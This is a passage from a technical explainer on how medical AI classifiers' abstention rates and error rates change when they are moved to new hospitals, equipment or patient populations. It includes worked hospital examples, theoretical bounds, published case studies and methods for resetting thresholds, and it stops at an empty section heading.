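A change of equipment can alter patients' scores even when their health is the same. Suppose a blood test is negative below 40 units, positive above 60, and uncertain in between, and a new batch of reagents makes readings 10% too high. A patient whose true value is 38 now has a reading of 41.8 and gets no answer, while one whose true value is 56 has a reading of 61.6 and gets a positive result.

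In true values, the uncertain zone has moved from 40–60 to about 36.4–54.5. Patients between 36.4 and 40 enter it and patients between 54.5 and 60 leave it. The abstention rate rises if more patients enter than leave, which is likely when most patients are healthy. If equal numbers enter and leave, the rate doesn't change, but the test still gives positive results to people it should have sent for a scan.

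A small change in confidence scores can change the abstention rate a lot if many patients have scores near the threshold. For example, if new equipment changes each score by at most 0.02 and the threshold is 0.85, only patients whose old scores were between 0.83 and 0.87 can cross it.

A change of scanner may barely affect a classifier's scores. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, varied the mix of scanners in a collection of mammograms from six machines. With 250 exams, a statistical test on the classifier's outputs detected only 25% of the changes. Tests on image features detected at least 80%, unless the features came from an untrained network. When they varied the share of women among patients with chest X-rays, the test on outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes, about as many as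 it would report by chance if nothing had changed. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a steady abstention rate that its images are still the same. A detected change also doesn't mean that the classifier made more errors, since a good classifier should ignore differences unrelated to the disease.

### The same findings with a different diagnosis

The link between findings and disease can also change. Castro and colleagues give the example of an international project in which some centres use different grading scales or less experienced doctors. The same scan could then be labelled as disease at one centre but not at another.

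Suppose Hospital A adopts a broader definition of the disease, under which 30 of the 640 patients whom the classifier correctly called healthy now count as sick. If nothing else changes, the classifier's errors rise from 52 to 82 and its selective risk from 6.5% to 10.3%. The abstention rate stays at 20%, because the classifier computes its scores from the findings, which have not changed.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) checks this on about 1.4 million loans from 2008 to 2018, using a simple model trained on the 2008 loans to predict which borrowers would default. The experiment reversed the recorded outcomes of some later loans, rising from 3% of them in 2009 to 25% from 2013 on. Four statistics that don't use the outcomes, including one on the distribution of the model's confidence, showed a change of exactly zero in every year,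 because the reversals changed nothing that they measure. An abstention rate doesn't use the outcomes either, so it can't reveal a change in outcomes like this one.

### Confident answers to random noise

The abstention rate can also fall when it ought to rise. Pugnana and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 collections of images, then tested them on images made of random pixels. A good selection function should refuse all of these, but none of the 16 methods did so on every collection.

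The results depended heavily on the training images. Most methods trained on photographed house numbers refused to classify nearly all the noise images when the cap on abstention was at least 10%, but most methods trained on tissue images classified nearly all of them at every cap. If a faulty scanner sent noise images to one of these tissue classifiers, the abstention rate would fall towards zero, and a hospital that checked only whether the rate stayed under the cap would see no problem.

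Pugnana and colleagues got their best results on noise images from an ensemble of ten networks trained from different starting points and scored by how uncertain their outputs were. Averaged over the 20 collections, this ensemble still answered 15% of the noise images at a 30% cap and 46% at a 1% cap. When they scored the same networks by their average highest probability, the ensemble answered 22% and 70%, even though this score gave the lowest error rates on ordinary images. So the score that best identifies likely mistakes among familiar cases may not be the best at detecting unfamiliar ones.

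Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, explain how a network can be so confident about something it has never seen. Their result covers networks built from ReLU units, a common design in which each unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs change at a constant rate. If we start at almost any input x and multiply it by an ever larger number α, we eventually enter a region that we never leave. There the network's output for diagnosis k is

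$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

The slope v_k · x normally differs between diagnoses, so the gap between their outputs grows in proportion to α. The network converts this gap into a probability. With two diagnoses, a gap of 2 gives the likelier one a probability of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. When α is large enough, the network therefore gives one diagnosis a probability close to 100%, even though the input is far from every training patient.

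A mismatch of units could cause this in a hospital. Some laboratories report glucose in mmol/L and others in mg/dL, where the number is 18 times as large. If a diabetes classifier expects mmol/L but receives mg/dL, it would read a normal value of 5 as 90 and would probably be very confident that the patient was diabetic. No threshold on the confidence score would make it abstain. Hein and colleagues note that neither an option to reject nor a rescaling of the probabilities solves the problem. Their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so the evidence there comes from experiments such as the one with noise.

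### Refusing for ambiguity and refusing for novelty

A confidence threshold makes a classifier refuse ambiguous patients, but it can miss novel ones. More training patients of the same kind would not resolve an ambiguous case, though a different test might. To refuse novel patients, the classifier needs a measure of how similar each patient is to those it was trained on.

Pugnana and colleagues list several ways to build a classifier that refuses unfamiliar cases. Designers can estimate how common each combination of findings was in the training data and refuse cases with rare combinations, or train a separate model to recognize cases unlike the training data. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, discuss distance-based scores, which compare a new case with the nearest training cases or with the average case of each class. In one of their versions, a case gets a high score if it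 is close to training cases that the classifier got right and far from those it got wrong. They also add such a score to one based on confidence, since each can make up for weaknesses in the other.

Another approach is to change the network so that its confidence drops on inputs unlike its training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign low confidence to noise images, and found that these networks were also less confident on images from unrelated datasets. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that receives most of the probability when an input is far from the training data.

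Heng and Soh also separate two kinds of unfamiliar case. In the first, the classifier's usual answer can still be right, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats is given a painting of a cat. In the second, none of its possible answers is right, as when it is given an animal it has no label for, or when a classifier that chooses between two diseases is given a patient with a third.

A classifier that refuses novel patients abstains more often when more of its patients are novel, as it should, but its abstention rate can still exceed the cap. If every image from a new scanner looks unfamiliar, the classifier may refuse them all. That is safer than answering with false confidence, but the clinic would then have to review every patient itself.

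### How far the rate can move

There is a limit on the change that holds for every kind of shift. Let F(s) be the share of the old patients with a confidence score below s, and G(s) the share of the new patients. With a threshold t, the abstention rate was F(t) and is now G(t). The change at one particular threshold can't be larger than the largest gap anywhere between the two curves:

$$|G(t) - F(t)| \;\le\; \sup_s |G(s) - F(s)|$$

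The right-hand side is the Kolmogorov distance between the two distributions of scores. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives this bound for conformal prediction, which returns a range of answers designed to contain the true one a chosen share of the time. The scores in that paper depend on the true outcome, so measuring the distance requires outcomes for the new cases. A confidence score doesn't depend on the true diagnosis, so a hospital can measure the distance by running the classifier on its own patients.

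In the loan data from *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, before any outcomes were reversed, the distance between the distributions of the model's confidence scores in 2008 and 2009 was 0.069. The abstention rate at any fixed threshold would therefore have changed by at most 7 points. By 2013 the distance was 0.406, so the rate could have changed by up to 41 points at the worst threshold. It may have changed much less at other thresholds, because two distributions can differ widely among confident cases and still have the same share of cases below the threshold.

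If only the prevalence changes, a classifier's abstention rate can't change by more than the prevalence does. An increase from 20% to 50% sick patients can therefore change the rate by at most 30 percentage points for any classifier, and changes it by 7.5 points for Hospital A's.

Sampling error adds to the possible change in the rate. If the threshold-setting set guarantees a rate within 4.3 points of the target on similar patients, and the distance to the new hospital is 10 points, the rate there will be within 14.3 points of the target. A larger threshold-setting set from the old hospital reduces only the 4.3 points of sampling error. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) finds the same limitation for conformal prediction, where the part of the bound due to the shift remains whether designers set one threshold for all patients or one for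 each group.

Xu and colleagues also derive a bound from the average amount by which the scores move, W, and the highest density of the old scores, L:

$$|G(t) - F(t)| \;\le\; \sqrt{2LW}$$

The density matters because it measures how tightly patients' scores can cluster around a threshold. The bound is loose: if the scores move by 0.01 on average and L is 5, it allows the abstention rate to change by 32 percentage points. A hospital that already has scores for its new patients can count the abstentions directly and needs neither bound. The bounds are more useful before the designers have chosen a threshold, or for judging how badly a different threshold might have done.

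### What a hospital can find out without diagnoses

When the abstention rate changes, the hospital will want to know why, but it may not have confirmed diagnoses for months. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need them. It compares the classifier's outputs and general image features for the new images with those for a reference set. If either differs, the method estimates the new prevalence from the outputs and resamples the reference set to match it. If the features then agree, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the method compares the outputs again to determine whether prevalence has changed too.

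Tests of the method for identifying shifts used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and created the shifts by choosing which images to include. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of the prevalence shifts and 85% of the cases where prevalence and images had both changed. With 500 images, or 250 mammogram exams, it identified 89% of the changes in equipment. It can't distinguish a change of equipment from a change in the kind of patient, since both alter the images. Records of age, sex and scanner type can help distinguish them.

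Hospital B could do a simpler check by hand. At Hospital A, the classifier gave a positive result to 54% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. If only prevalence has changed, the share of positive results at Hospital B should be 0.54π′ + 0.05(1 − π′), where π′ is Hospital B's prevalence. The actual share is 295/1,000, which gives π′ = 50%, the same prevalence calculated from the abstention rate of 27.5%. If a new scanner had raised the abstention rate to 27.5% but left the share of positive results at Hospital A's 14.8%, the positive results would have given a prevalence of 20%, and the disagreement would have ruled out prevalence as the only cause.

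Agreement doesn't prove that prevalence is the cause. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that without the true outcomes, one can detect only a shift that alters the inputs. Even then, the same inputs can have more than one explanation. Hospital B has 295 positive results, 430 negative ones and 275 abstentions. Those counts fit a hospital with 500 sick patients, but they also fit one where the same share of patients with each result are sick as at Hospital A: 73% of the positives, 1.8% of the negatives and 40% of the abstentions. That hospital would have only about 333 sick patients, and its selective risk would be 12.1% instead of 7.6%. To tell which explanation is right, Hospital B has to confirm the diagnoses of at least some of its patients.

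## What happened when fixed thresholds met new patients

Several research teams have set an abstention threshold on one group of patients and applied it unchanged to another. The abstention rate nearly tripled in one of these studies and barely changed in another. Because each study had confirmed diagnoses for both groups, we can also check how much of a change comes from a difference in prevalence.

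### Lung nodules in a screening trial and a hospital

A lung nodule is a small spot on a CT scan that may or may not be cancer. Peeters, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation*, studied a program in which 20 neural networks each estimate the probability p that a nodule is malignant. They measured the program's uncertainty by the average entropy of the 20 estimates:

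$$\bar H = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\big[-p_i\log_2 p_i-(1-p_i)\log_2(1-p_i)\big]$$

Each term is 1 when a network's estimate is 50%, and falls toward 0 as the estimate approaches 0% or 100%. The program abstains when the average of these terms is above a threshold.

Peeters and colleagues set two thresholds using 883 nodules from a Danish screening trial, none of which were in the program's training data. One threshold marked the most uncertain 10% of the nodules and the other the most uncertain 5%. The 10% threshold was an entropy of 0.51, so if all 20 networks gave the same risk estimate, the program would abstain when that estimate was between about 11% and 89%.

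They then applied both thresholds to 374 nodules from a Dutch academic hospital, where doctors had ordered the scans for clinical reasons. With one threshold, the program was uncertain about 27% of nodules instead of 10%, and with the other, 15% instead of 5%. Chance variation in samples of this size has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so it can't explain these increases.

Prevalence seems an obvious explanation, since 7% of the trial nodules were malignant but 55% of the hospital ones were. The program abstained on 38% of malignant nodules in the trial and 8% of benign ones. Combining those two rates at the hospital's prevalence predicts an overall rate of 25%, close to the actual 27%. But the separate rates show that the close match is a coincidence:

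| Nodules classed as uncertain | Screening trial | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 25 of 65 (38%) | 48 of 207 (23%) |
| Benign | 64 of 818 (8%) | 53 of 167 (32%) |
| All | 89 of 883 (10%) | 101 of 374 (27%) |

The abstention rate quadrupled for benign nodules and fell by more than a third for malignant ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the overall rate. Anyone who compared only the overall rates would have wrongly concluded that prevalence explained almost all of the change.

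Nodule size is part of the explanation. In both the trial and the hospital, the program abstained more often on large benign nodules than on small ones, and the hospital's benign nodules were larger, averaging 9.3 mm against 6.5 mm in the trial. The hospital's malignant nodules were also larger, averaging 28.0 mm against 14.6 mm, which probably made many of them easier to recognize. But if the program had abstained on each size group of benign nodules as often as it did in the trial, the hospital's mix of sizes would have raised the abstention rate for benign nodules only from 8% to 12%. The rate also rose within every size group, including from 2% to 12% for benign nodules under 6 mm.

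Peeters and colleagues also suspect that differences in scanning contributed. The trial used low-dose CT under controlled conditions, while the hospital used varied protocols, some with a contrast agent. The data can't separate the effect of scanning from the effects of other differences between the nodules. The low rate for malignant nodules may also be partly due to how the researchers identified cancers at the hospital. They matched nodules to a national cancer registry and kept only confident matches, which may have favoured large, obvious tumours.

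The extra abstentions did little to improve the predictions that remained. Peeters and colleagues measured sensitivity at 95% specificity, with the risk cutoff set so that 95% of benign nodules test negative. In the trial, leaving out the most uncertain 10% of nodules raised sensitivity from 68% to 83%. At the hospital, leaving out 27% raised it only from 32% to 34%. The hospital figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 54%, but even the top of that range is well below the trial's 83%.

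The program did almost as well at the hospital as in the trial when measured by how often it gives a randomly chosen malignant nodule a higher risk than a randomly chosen benign one. Among nodules it classed as certain, this happened 93% of the time in the trial and 90% at the hospital. This measure averages over all such pairs, but sensitivity at 95% specificity depends heavily on the few benign nodules with the highest risk scores. The hospital's large benign nodules probably included more that resembled cancer.

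### Cancer reports from two other registries

In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that reads pathology reports (written descriptions of tissue samples) for US cancer registries. It extracts six items from each report, including the organ where the cancer began (the site) and the type of tumour tissue (the histology). They wanted at least 95% accuracy on the reports it answered and capped abstention at 50%.

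For each item, the network has an extra output, q, for the probability of abstaining. If L is the ordinary loss on the possible answers, the training loss for a report is

$$(1-q)\,L + \alpha\,\log\frac{1}{1-q}$$

Raising q reduces the first term and increases the second. For a given L, the total is lowest at q = 0 if L is no larger than α, and at q = 1 − α/L otherwise. With α = 0.5, the ideal q is 0.5 for a report with a loss of 1 and 0.75 for a report with a loss of 2. The network therefore learns to abstain on reports it is likely to misclassify, and a larger α makes it abstain less.

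Dhaubhadel and colleagues adjusted α during training to keep abstention under the cap, then kept it fixed. They used about 320,000 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky, held out a fifth for testing, and then also tested the classifier on reports from Utah and New Jersey.

| Item | Abstention rate, Louisiana and Kentucky | Abstention rate, Utah and New Jersey | Selective accuracy, Louisiana and Kentucky | Selective accuracy, Utah and New Jersey |
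|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 24.5% | 28.9% | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| Histology | 38.8% | 47.4% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Site and histology together | 49.4% | 56.1% | 90.2% | 87.9% |

The abstention rate rose for five of the six items and stayed at zero for the other, while accuracy on answered reports fell slightly for all six. Histology had the largest increase, 8.6 points, but started far enough below the 50% cap to stay under it. The rate for the combination of site and histology was already almost at the cap, so a smaller increase of 6.7 points pushed it over.

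Capping the abstention rate for each item doesn't cap the combined rate at the same level. If the classifier had abstained on histology for every report where it abstained on site, the combined rate would have been 38.8%. It was 49.4% because the classifier abstained on site for many reports where it didn't abstain on histology. For five items together, the rate was 72% in Louisiana and Kentucky and 76% in Utah and New Jersey.

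Dhaubhadel and colleagues looked for causes of abstention by masking words in individual reports and observing how the classifier's output changed. Mentions of metastasis, the spread of a cancer, were one cause. Words beginning with "metast" appeared in 65% of the lung cancer reports it abstained on and 40% of those it classified correctly. Reports that mention metastasis may discuss several organs, while the registry records only the one where the cancer began. A registry with more of these reports would probably have more abstentions, but the researchers didn't compare how common these reports were in the four states.

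Freezing α could not keep the abstention rate constant because α sets the penalty for abstaining, as in Chow's formulation, and the resulting rate depends on how much noise and uncertainty the reports contain.

### Sepsis in emergency and intensive care

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, used data from 1,809 emergency patients in Palermo to train five kinds of model to detect it from blood tests. Each model answered only if its confidence was above 0.75. The researchers did not choose this threshold to produce a particular abstention rate.

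The five models abstained on 2% to 8% of the held-out patients from Palermo. Campagner and colleagues then retrained the models on all the emergency patients and applied the same rule to five other groups of patients, from Palermo's intensive care unit and four other Italian hospitals. The abstention rate stayed below 30% except in three of the groups, where the random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees, abstained on 30% to 50% of patients.

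The random forest abstained on 8% of the held-out Palermo patients, but in three of the five groups its abstention rate was nearly four times that or more. One reason may be that the forest averages its trees' predictions. When some trees predict sepsis and others don't, the average falls in the middle, where the forest abstains. Unfamiliar combinations of blood values could make such disagreements more common.

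Too much changed at once to identify the cause. Only 4.6% of the training patients had sepsis, compared with 6% to 34% in the other groups. Three of the groups were in intensive care. C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, averaged 23 mg/L in the training patients and more than 80 mg/L in three of the other groups. Some hospitals used a newer definition of sepsis, although that alone can't affect the abstention rate. One hospital in Milan lacked the models' most informative measurement, monocyte distribution width, which describes how much certain white blood cells vary in size, so the researchers had to estimate it from the other values.

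The effect of different patients is easier to see in a simple rule that Campagner and colleagues derived with clinicians. The rule abstains only when a patient's neutrophil count is above 8.6 and the monocyte distribution width is above 20.5 but no higher than 24.1. It abstained on 10% of the held-out Palermo patients. The average neutrophil count was 7.2 in Palermo's emergency department but 12.7 in its intensive care unit, so a larger share of intensive care patients would meet the neutrophil condition. The abstention rate also depends on the monocyte distribution width, because the rule classifies patients with a width above 24.1 as having sepsis.

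Campagner and colleagues conclude that abstaining improved performance with minimal effect on coverage. This conclusion is reasonable for Palermo's emergency patients, but less so for the random forest elsewhere. A hospital that expected 8 undecided patients in every 100 and got 30 or more would need a different plan for handling them.

### An Alzheimer's blood test that kept its rate

*Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care* (Palmqvist, Warmenhoven and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 1,767 people with cognitive symptoms for p-tau217, a protein whose level in the blood rises with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers set two cutoffs using patients at a memory clinic in Malmö, Sweden. In that group, the lower cutoff, 0.22 pg/ml, gave 95% sensitivity, and the upper cutoff, 0.34 pg/ml, gave 95% specificity. Results between the cutoffs were intermediate,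 which is this test's form of abstention. The researchers then applied the same cutoffs to four other groups.

| Group | Patients | Share with Alzheimer's pathology | Intermediate results | Accuracy of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö, where they set the cutoffs | 337 | 45% | 17% | 93% |
| Gothenburg | 165 | 56% | 12–14% | 94% |
| Barcelona | 487 | 66% | 12–14% | 94% |
| Brescia | 230 | 71% | 12–14% | 92% |
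| Swedish primary care | 548 | 45% | 16% | 92% |

The share of intermediate results was never higher than in Malmö, although the prevalence ranged from 45% to 71%. We would expect this if the test gives intermediate results about equally often for people with and without the disease. The share probably also stayed down because everyone had cognitive symptoms and the researchers used an automated test. The small decreases in the three other cities could be partly due to chance.

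Although the abstention rate was steady, negative results were not equally reliable in every group. In Brescia, 84% of them were correct, compared with at least 90% in the other groups. Palmqvist and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the high prevalence there.

The rate of intermediate results also varied between groups of patients. It was 19–20% among older people and those with chronic kidney disease. Compared with younger people, older people had higher p-tau217 levels if they didn't have Alzheimer's pathology and lower levels if they did. Both differences bring older patients' levels closer to the intermediate range.

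*Plasma p-tau217, quantified by the fully automated LUMIPULSE G platform, outperforms p-tau181* (Silva-Spínola, Durães and colleagues, 2026) reports many more intermediate results for the same protein and make of test. The study set cutoffs of 0.14 and 0.43 pg/ml on 395 patients in Coimbra, Portugal. Results fell between these cutoffs for 24% of 99 held-out Coimbra patients and 29% of 100 patients in Lisbon. With groups this small, the 5-point difference could easily be chance. The study also doesn't test a change of laboratory, since the Coimbra laboratory measured all the blood samples. The researchers had picked the Coimbra split from five candidates, partly because the test performed well on its held-out patients.

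Both teams aimed for 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, yet Coimbra's middle zone is more than twice as wide as Malmö's. A patient with a level of 0.40 would get a positive result with Malmö's cutoffs and an intermediate one with Coimbra's. The teams defined the disease by different measurements in spinal fluid, which may explain some of the difference. Malmö's zone lies entirely inside Coimbra's, so Malmö's cutoffs could not have left more Portuguese patients without an answer than Coimbra's did, though they would probably have produced more errors. The higher abstention rate in Portugal therefore reflects the choice of cutoffs as well as the patients.

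### The 20% ceiling and people over 80

The Portuguese rates are above the recommended ceiling of 15 to 20% for intermediate results. The ceiling comes from a group of specialists and companies that the Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease convened in 2022. According to Alzforum, the group had found that about the same share of spinal fluid tests give results too close to the cutoff to be clear. The ceiling is therefore meant to keep blood tests from being undecided more often than the established test, whereas Pietraszek's caps are based on how many follow-up tests a clinic can manage.

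The group's recommendations, *Acceptable performance of blood biomarker tests of amyloid pathology* (Schindler, Galasko and colleagues), also set accuracy standards. In primary care, a blood test used to decide who needs further testing should have a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85%. A ceiling on the share of results in the middle zone is a useful addition, because a manufacturer can make a test's clear results more accurate just by widening that zone.

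Each intermediate blood result also means more testing. *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease*, a consensus statement by Belgian experts, recommends following up with a spinal fluid test or a PET scan for deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain. If a clinic at the ceiling sent 200 of its 1,000 patients for spinal fluid tests and 15 to 20% of those results were also unclear, 30 to 40 patients would still have no answer. The number could well be higher, because people with borderline blood results may be more likely to have borderline spinal fluid results.

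In *Age‐related increase in plasma p‐tau217 in amyloid‐beta–negative cognitively unimpaired individuals*, Mammel, Gonzalez‐Ortiz and colleagues (2026) compared the ceiling with results from 360 Australians who had normal cognition and a negative amyloid scan. They took their cutoffs, 0.34 and 0.63 pg/ml, from an earlier study. These cutoffs apply to a different manufacturer's test and aren't interchangeable with Malmö's, where 0.34 was the upper cutoff.

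Overall, 13.1% of the results were intermediate, which is below the ceiling. But the rate was 6.1% for people under 70, 13.2% for those between 70 and 80, and 32.5% for those between 80 and 85. The overall rate is low because only 40 of the 360 people were over 80. At these rates, a population split equally between people in their seventies and people over 80 would have 23% intermediate results. Everyone in the study had a negative scan, so each intermediate result would have led to a follow-up test for someone without amyloid deposits.

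The 32.5% figure for the oldest group is uncertain because it represents only 13 of 40 people. The 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 48%, so the true rate could be close to the ceiling. The ceiling was also not meant for this population. In a comment on the Alzforum article, Schindler wrote that the recommendations did not consider people without cognitive impairment. The FDA likewise cleared the first Alzheimer's blood test only for people aged 55 and over with signs and symptoms of the disease. The Australian results support the conclusion that the rate rises with age more strongly than the conclusion that the test fails a standard.

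### Studies that recompute the cutoffs

Many studies report a classifier's results in two or more groups without testing one group's threshold on another. In *Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues studied 409 patients at a memory clinic in Henan, China, using 198 frozen blood samples from earlier patients and 211 fresh ones from later patients. They derived cutoffs with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity separately in each group, and fewer than 30% of results were intermediate.

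This shows how well the test can separate patients when the cutoffs suit them, but not how it would perform on the next group with the cutoffs unchanged. Among patients without amyloid deposits, the median p-tau217 level was 1.42 pg/ml in the frozen samples and 1.90 in the fresh ones, a third higher. Cutoffs from the frozen samples would therefore probably have classified some of the later patients as intermediate instead of negative. Hospital B would have the same problem if it chose a new threshold that withheld exactly 20% of its answers. It would report an abstention rate of 20%, and readers wouldn't learn that the original threshold gave 27.5%.

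Results at a chosen coverage, or averaged over every possible coverage, have the same limitation. A hospital could use them to compare uncertainty scores, but not to predict how many new patients an existing threshold would leave undecided. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier on images from inside the body, including some with a different resolution from its training images. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen positive image above a negative one fell from 99.4% to 72.3%. Its uncertainty scores still ranked cases better than chance, and its accuracy averaged 78.6% across coverage levels.

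*Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* describes a classifier used outside diagnosis, to identify hand gestures from electrical signals in the forearm. On a second dataset, where the electrode did not specifically target the muscle used in training, average uncertainty was about 0.92, close to the maximum, for good and bad performers alike. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points when the classifier answered only the least uncertain half of the cases, but selecting exactly half required a new threshold. A threshold set on the original data could have made the classifier refuse nearly all the cases.

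### Rates before and after the move

The table below includes only cutoffs that researchers applied unchanged to new patients. The development rates for Dhaubhadel and colleagues, Campagner and colleagues, and Silva-Spínola and colleagues come from held-out data, in the last case from patients in Coimbra.

| Study | Development rate | New rate | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peeters and colleagues, 10% threshold | 10% | 27% | More cancers, larger benign nodules, varied CT protocols |
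| Peeters and colleagues, 5% threshold | 5% | 15% | The same |
| Dhaubhadel and colleagues, site | 24.5% | 28.9% | Noisier or more ambiguous reports |
| Dhaubhadel and colleagues, site and histology | 49.4% | 56.1% | The same |
| Campagner and colleagues, random forest | 8% | 30–50% in three groups, under 30% in two | Sicker patients, different prevalence, a missing measurement in one group |
| Campagner and colleagues, four other models | 2–8% | Under 30% | The same |
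| Palmqvist and colleagues | 17% | 12–16% | Little change, possibly chance |
| Silva-Spínola and colleagues | 24% | 29% | Possibly chance |
| Mammel and colleagues | Not reported | 13.1% overall, 32.5% over age 80 | Higher p-tau217 levels with age |

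## Keeping the abstention rate or keeping the error rate at a new hospital

At Hospital B, the classifier leaves 275 of 1,000 patients without an answer, although its designers capped abstention at 20%. The hospital can keep the old threshold and find specialists for the extra 75 patients. Or it can lower the threshold so that the classifier answers 75 more of the hardest patients and leaves only 200 unanswered. If 60% of those 75 answers are right, the other 30 are wrong, and errors among answered patients rise from 55 of 725 (7.6%) to 85 of 800 (10.6%).

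The hospital could also raise the threshold to match Hospital A's error rate. Suppose the classifier withheld the 30 least confident of its 725 answers, and 10 of those 30 were wrong. The error rate would fall to 6.5%, but 305 patients would need a specialist.

| Threshold at Hospital B | Patients without an answer | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 275 | 55 of 725 | 7.6% |
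| Lowered to restore the cap | 200 | 85 of 800 | 10.6% |
| Raised to restore Hospital A's error rate | 305 | 45 of 695 | 6.5% |

Lowering the threshold avoids 75 referrals and adds 30 wrong diagnoses. In Chow's terms, that is worth doing only if a referral is more than 0.4 times as bad as a wrong diagnosis. Few hospitals would consider a referral that bad, but one with no spare specialists may have to lower the threshold anyway.

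The hospital can restore the cap using only its own patients' confidence scores, but it needs diagnoses to learn that the error rate is now 10.6%. It can get the most useful diagnoses before lowering the threshold, because the 75 patients in question currently go to specialists. The hospital can keep referring such patients for a while and compare the specialists' diagnoses with the classifier's withheld answers. If 45 of the 75 withheld answers are right, the 95% confidence interval for the share of right answers is about 49% to 70%, so lowering the threshold would add roughly 22 to 38 errors for every 75 such patients.

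### Resetting the threshold or realigning the scores

To reset the threshold, the hospital runs the classifier on a group of its own patients and takes the 20th percentile of their scores. This applies what Pugnana and colleagues call coverage-calibration to local patients. It assumes only that later patients at the hospital will resemble this group. If they do, the classifier will abstain on 20% of them, within the usual sampling margin, but its error rate is not guaranteed.

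The fifth of patients with the lowest scores may also no longer be those the classifier is most likely to get wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested this on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the shift grew, accuracy among answered cases fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve, because abstentions were no longer concentrated on the hard cases.

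A hospital can instead keep the threshold and adjust the scores. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that matches scores by rank. For example, if a patient's score is higher than 30% of the scores at the new site, the method replaces it with the score that was higher than 30% of those at the old site. The method needs no diagnoses, and 250 mammogram exams from the new site were enough for good results.

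The benefit depended on the scanner. On one, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose from 0.30 to 0.65. On two others it stayed at about 0.60 and 0.64, although the realignment brought sensitivity and specificity back into balance. The method can't restore a classifier's lost ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, because it doesn't change how the classifier ranks patients.

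Realigning the scores restores their old distribution, so it also restores the old abstention rate. But it restores the old shares of positive and negative results too, so it works only if the prevalence is about the same at both sites, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out. If Hospital B realigned its patients' probabilities of disease to match Hospital A's, it would have 148 positive results, 652 negative ones and 200 abstentions. Even if every patient with a positive result or an abstention were sick, that would account for only 348 of the hospital's 500 sick patients. At least 152 sick patients would therefore be called healthy, and at least 19% of the 800 answers would be wrong.

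### Reweighting the old patients

If the hospital knows how its patients differ from the old ones, it can reuse the old diagnoses. When only prevalence has changed, it weights each old patient by the new share of their group (sick or healthy) divided by the old share. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes how to estimate the new shares from patients without diagnoses, assuming that the distribution of findings within each group is the same as before.

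For Hospital B, the weight is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, for a sick patient and 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, for a healthy one. Hospital A's 12 missed patients then count as 30, its 40 false alarms as 25, and its 80 sick and 120 healthy abstentions as 200 and 75. These equal Hospital B's figures, although the calculation uses no diagnoses from Hospital B. The designers can repeat the calculation for other thresholds to see how many errors each would cause.

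The same weights correct the classifier's probabilities. If p is the probability of disease at Hospital A, the probability at Hospital B is

$$p' = \frac{2.5\,p}{2.5\,p + 0.625\,(1-p)}$$

With a threshold of 0.85, the classifier normally abstains when p is between 15% and 85%. After the correction, it abstains when p is between about 4% and 59%. If the original probabilities were accurate, every patient it diagnoses again has at most a 15% chance of a wrong diagnosis. The correction limits errors but doesn't bring the abstention rate back to 20%.

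When the mix of findings changes instead, the weight for a patient with findings x is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Designers can weight the old hospital's patients to match the new hospital's mix, estimating the weights by training a second classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. Rabanser and Papernot list such weighting among their remedies for distribution shift. Weighting assumes that the same findings indicate the same probability of disease at both hospitals. It fails if the new hospital has a kind of patient that the old one never had, because the old data contain no such patients to reweight.

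Uneven weights also make the estimates less precise. A common approximation for the effective number of patients is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, Hospital A's 1,000 patients, when weighted to resemble Hospital B's, give estimates about as precise as 640 equally weighted patients would.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error limit

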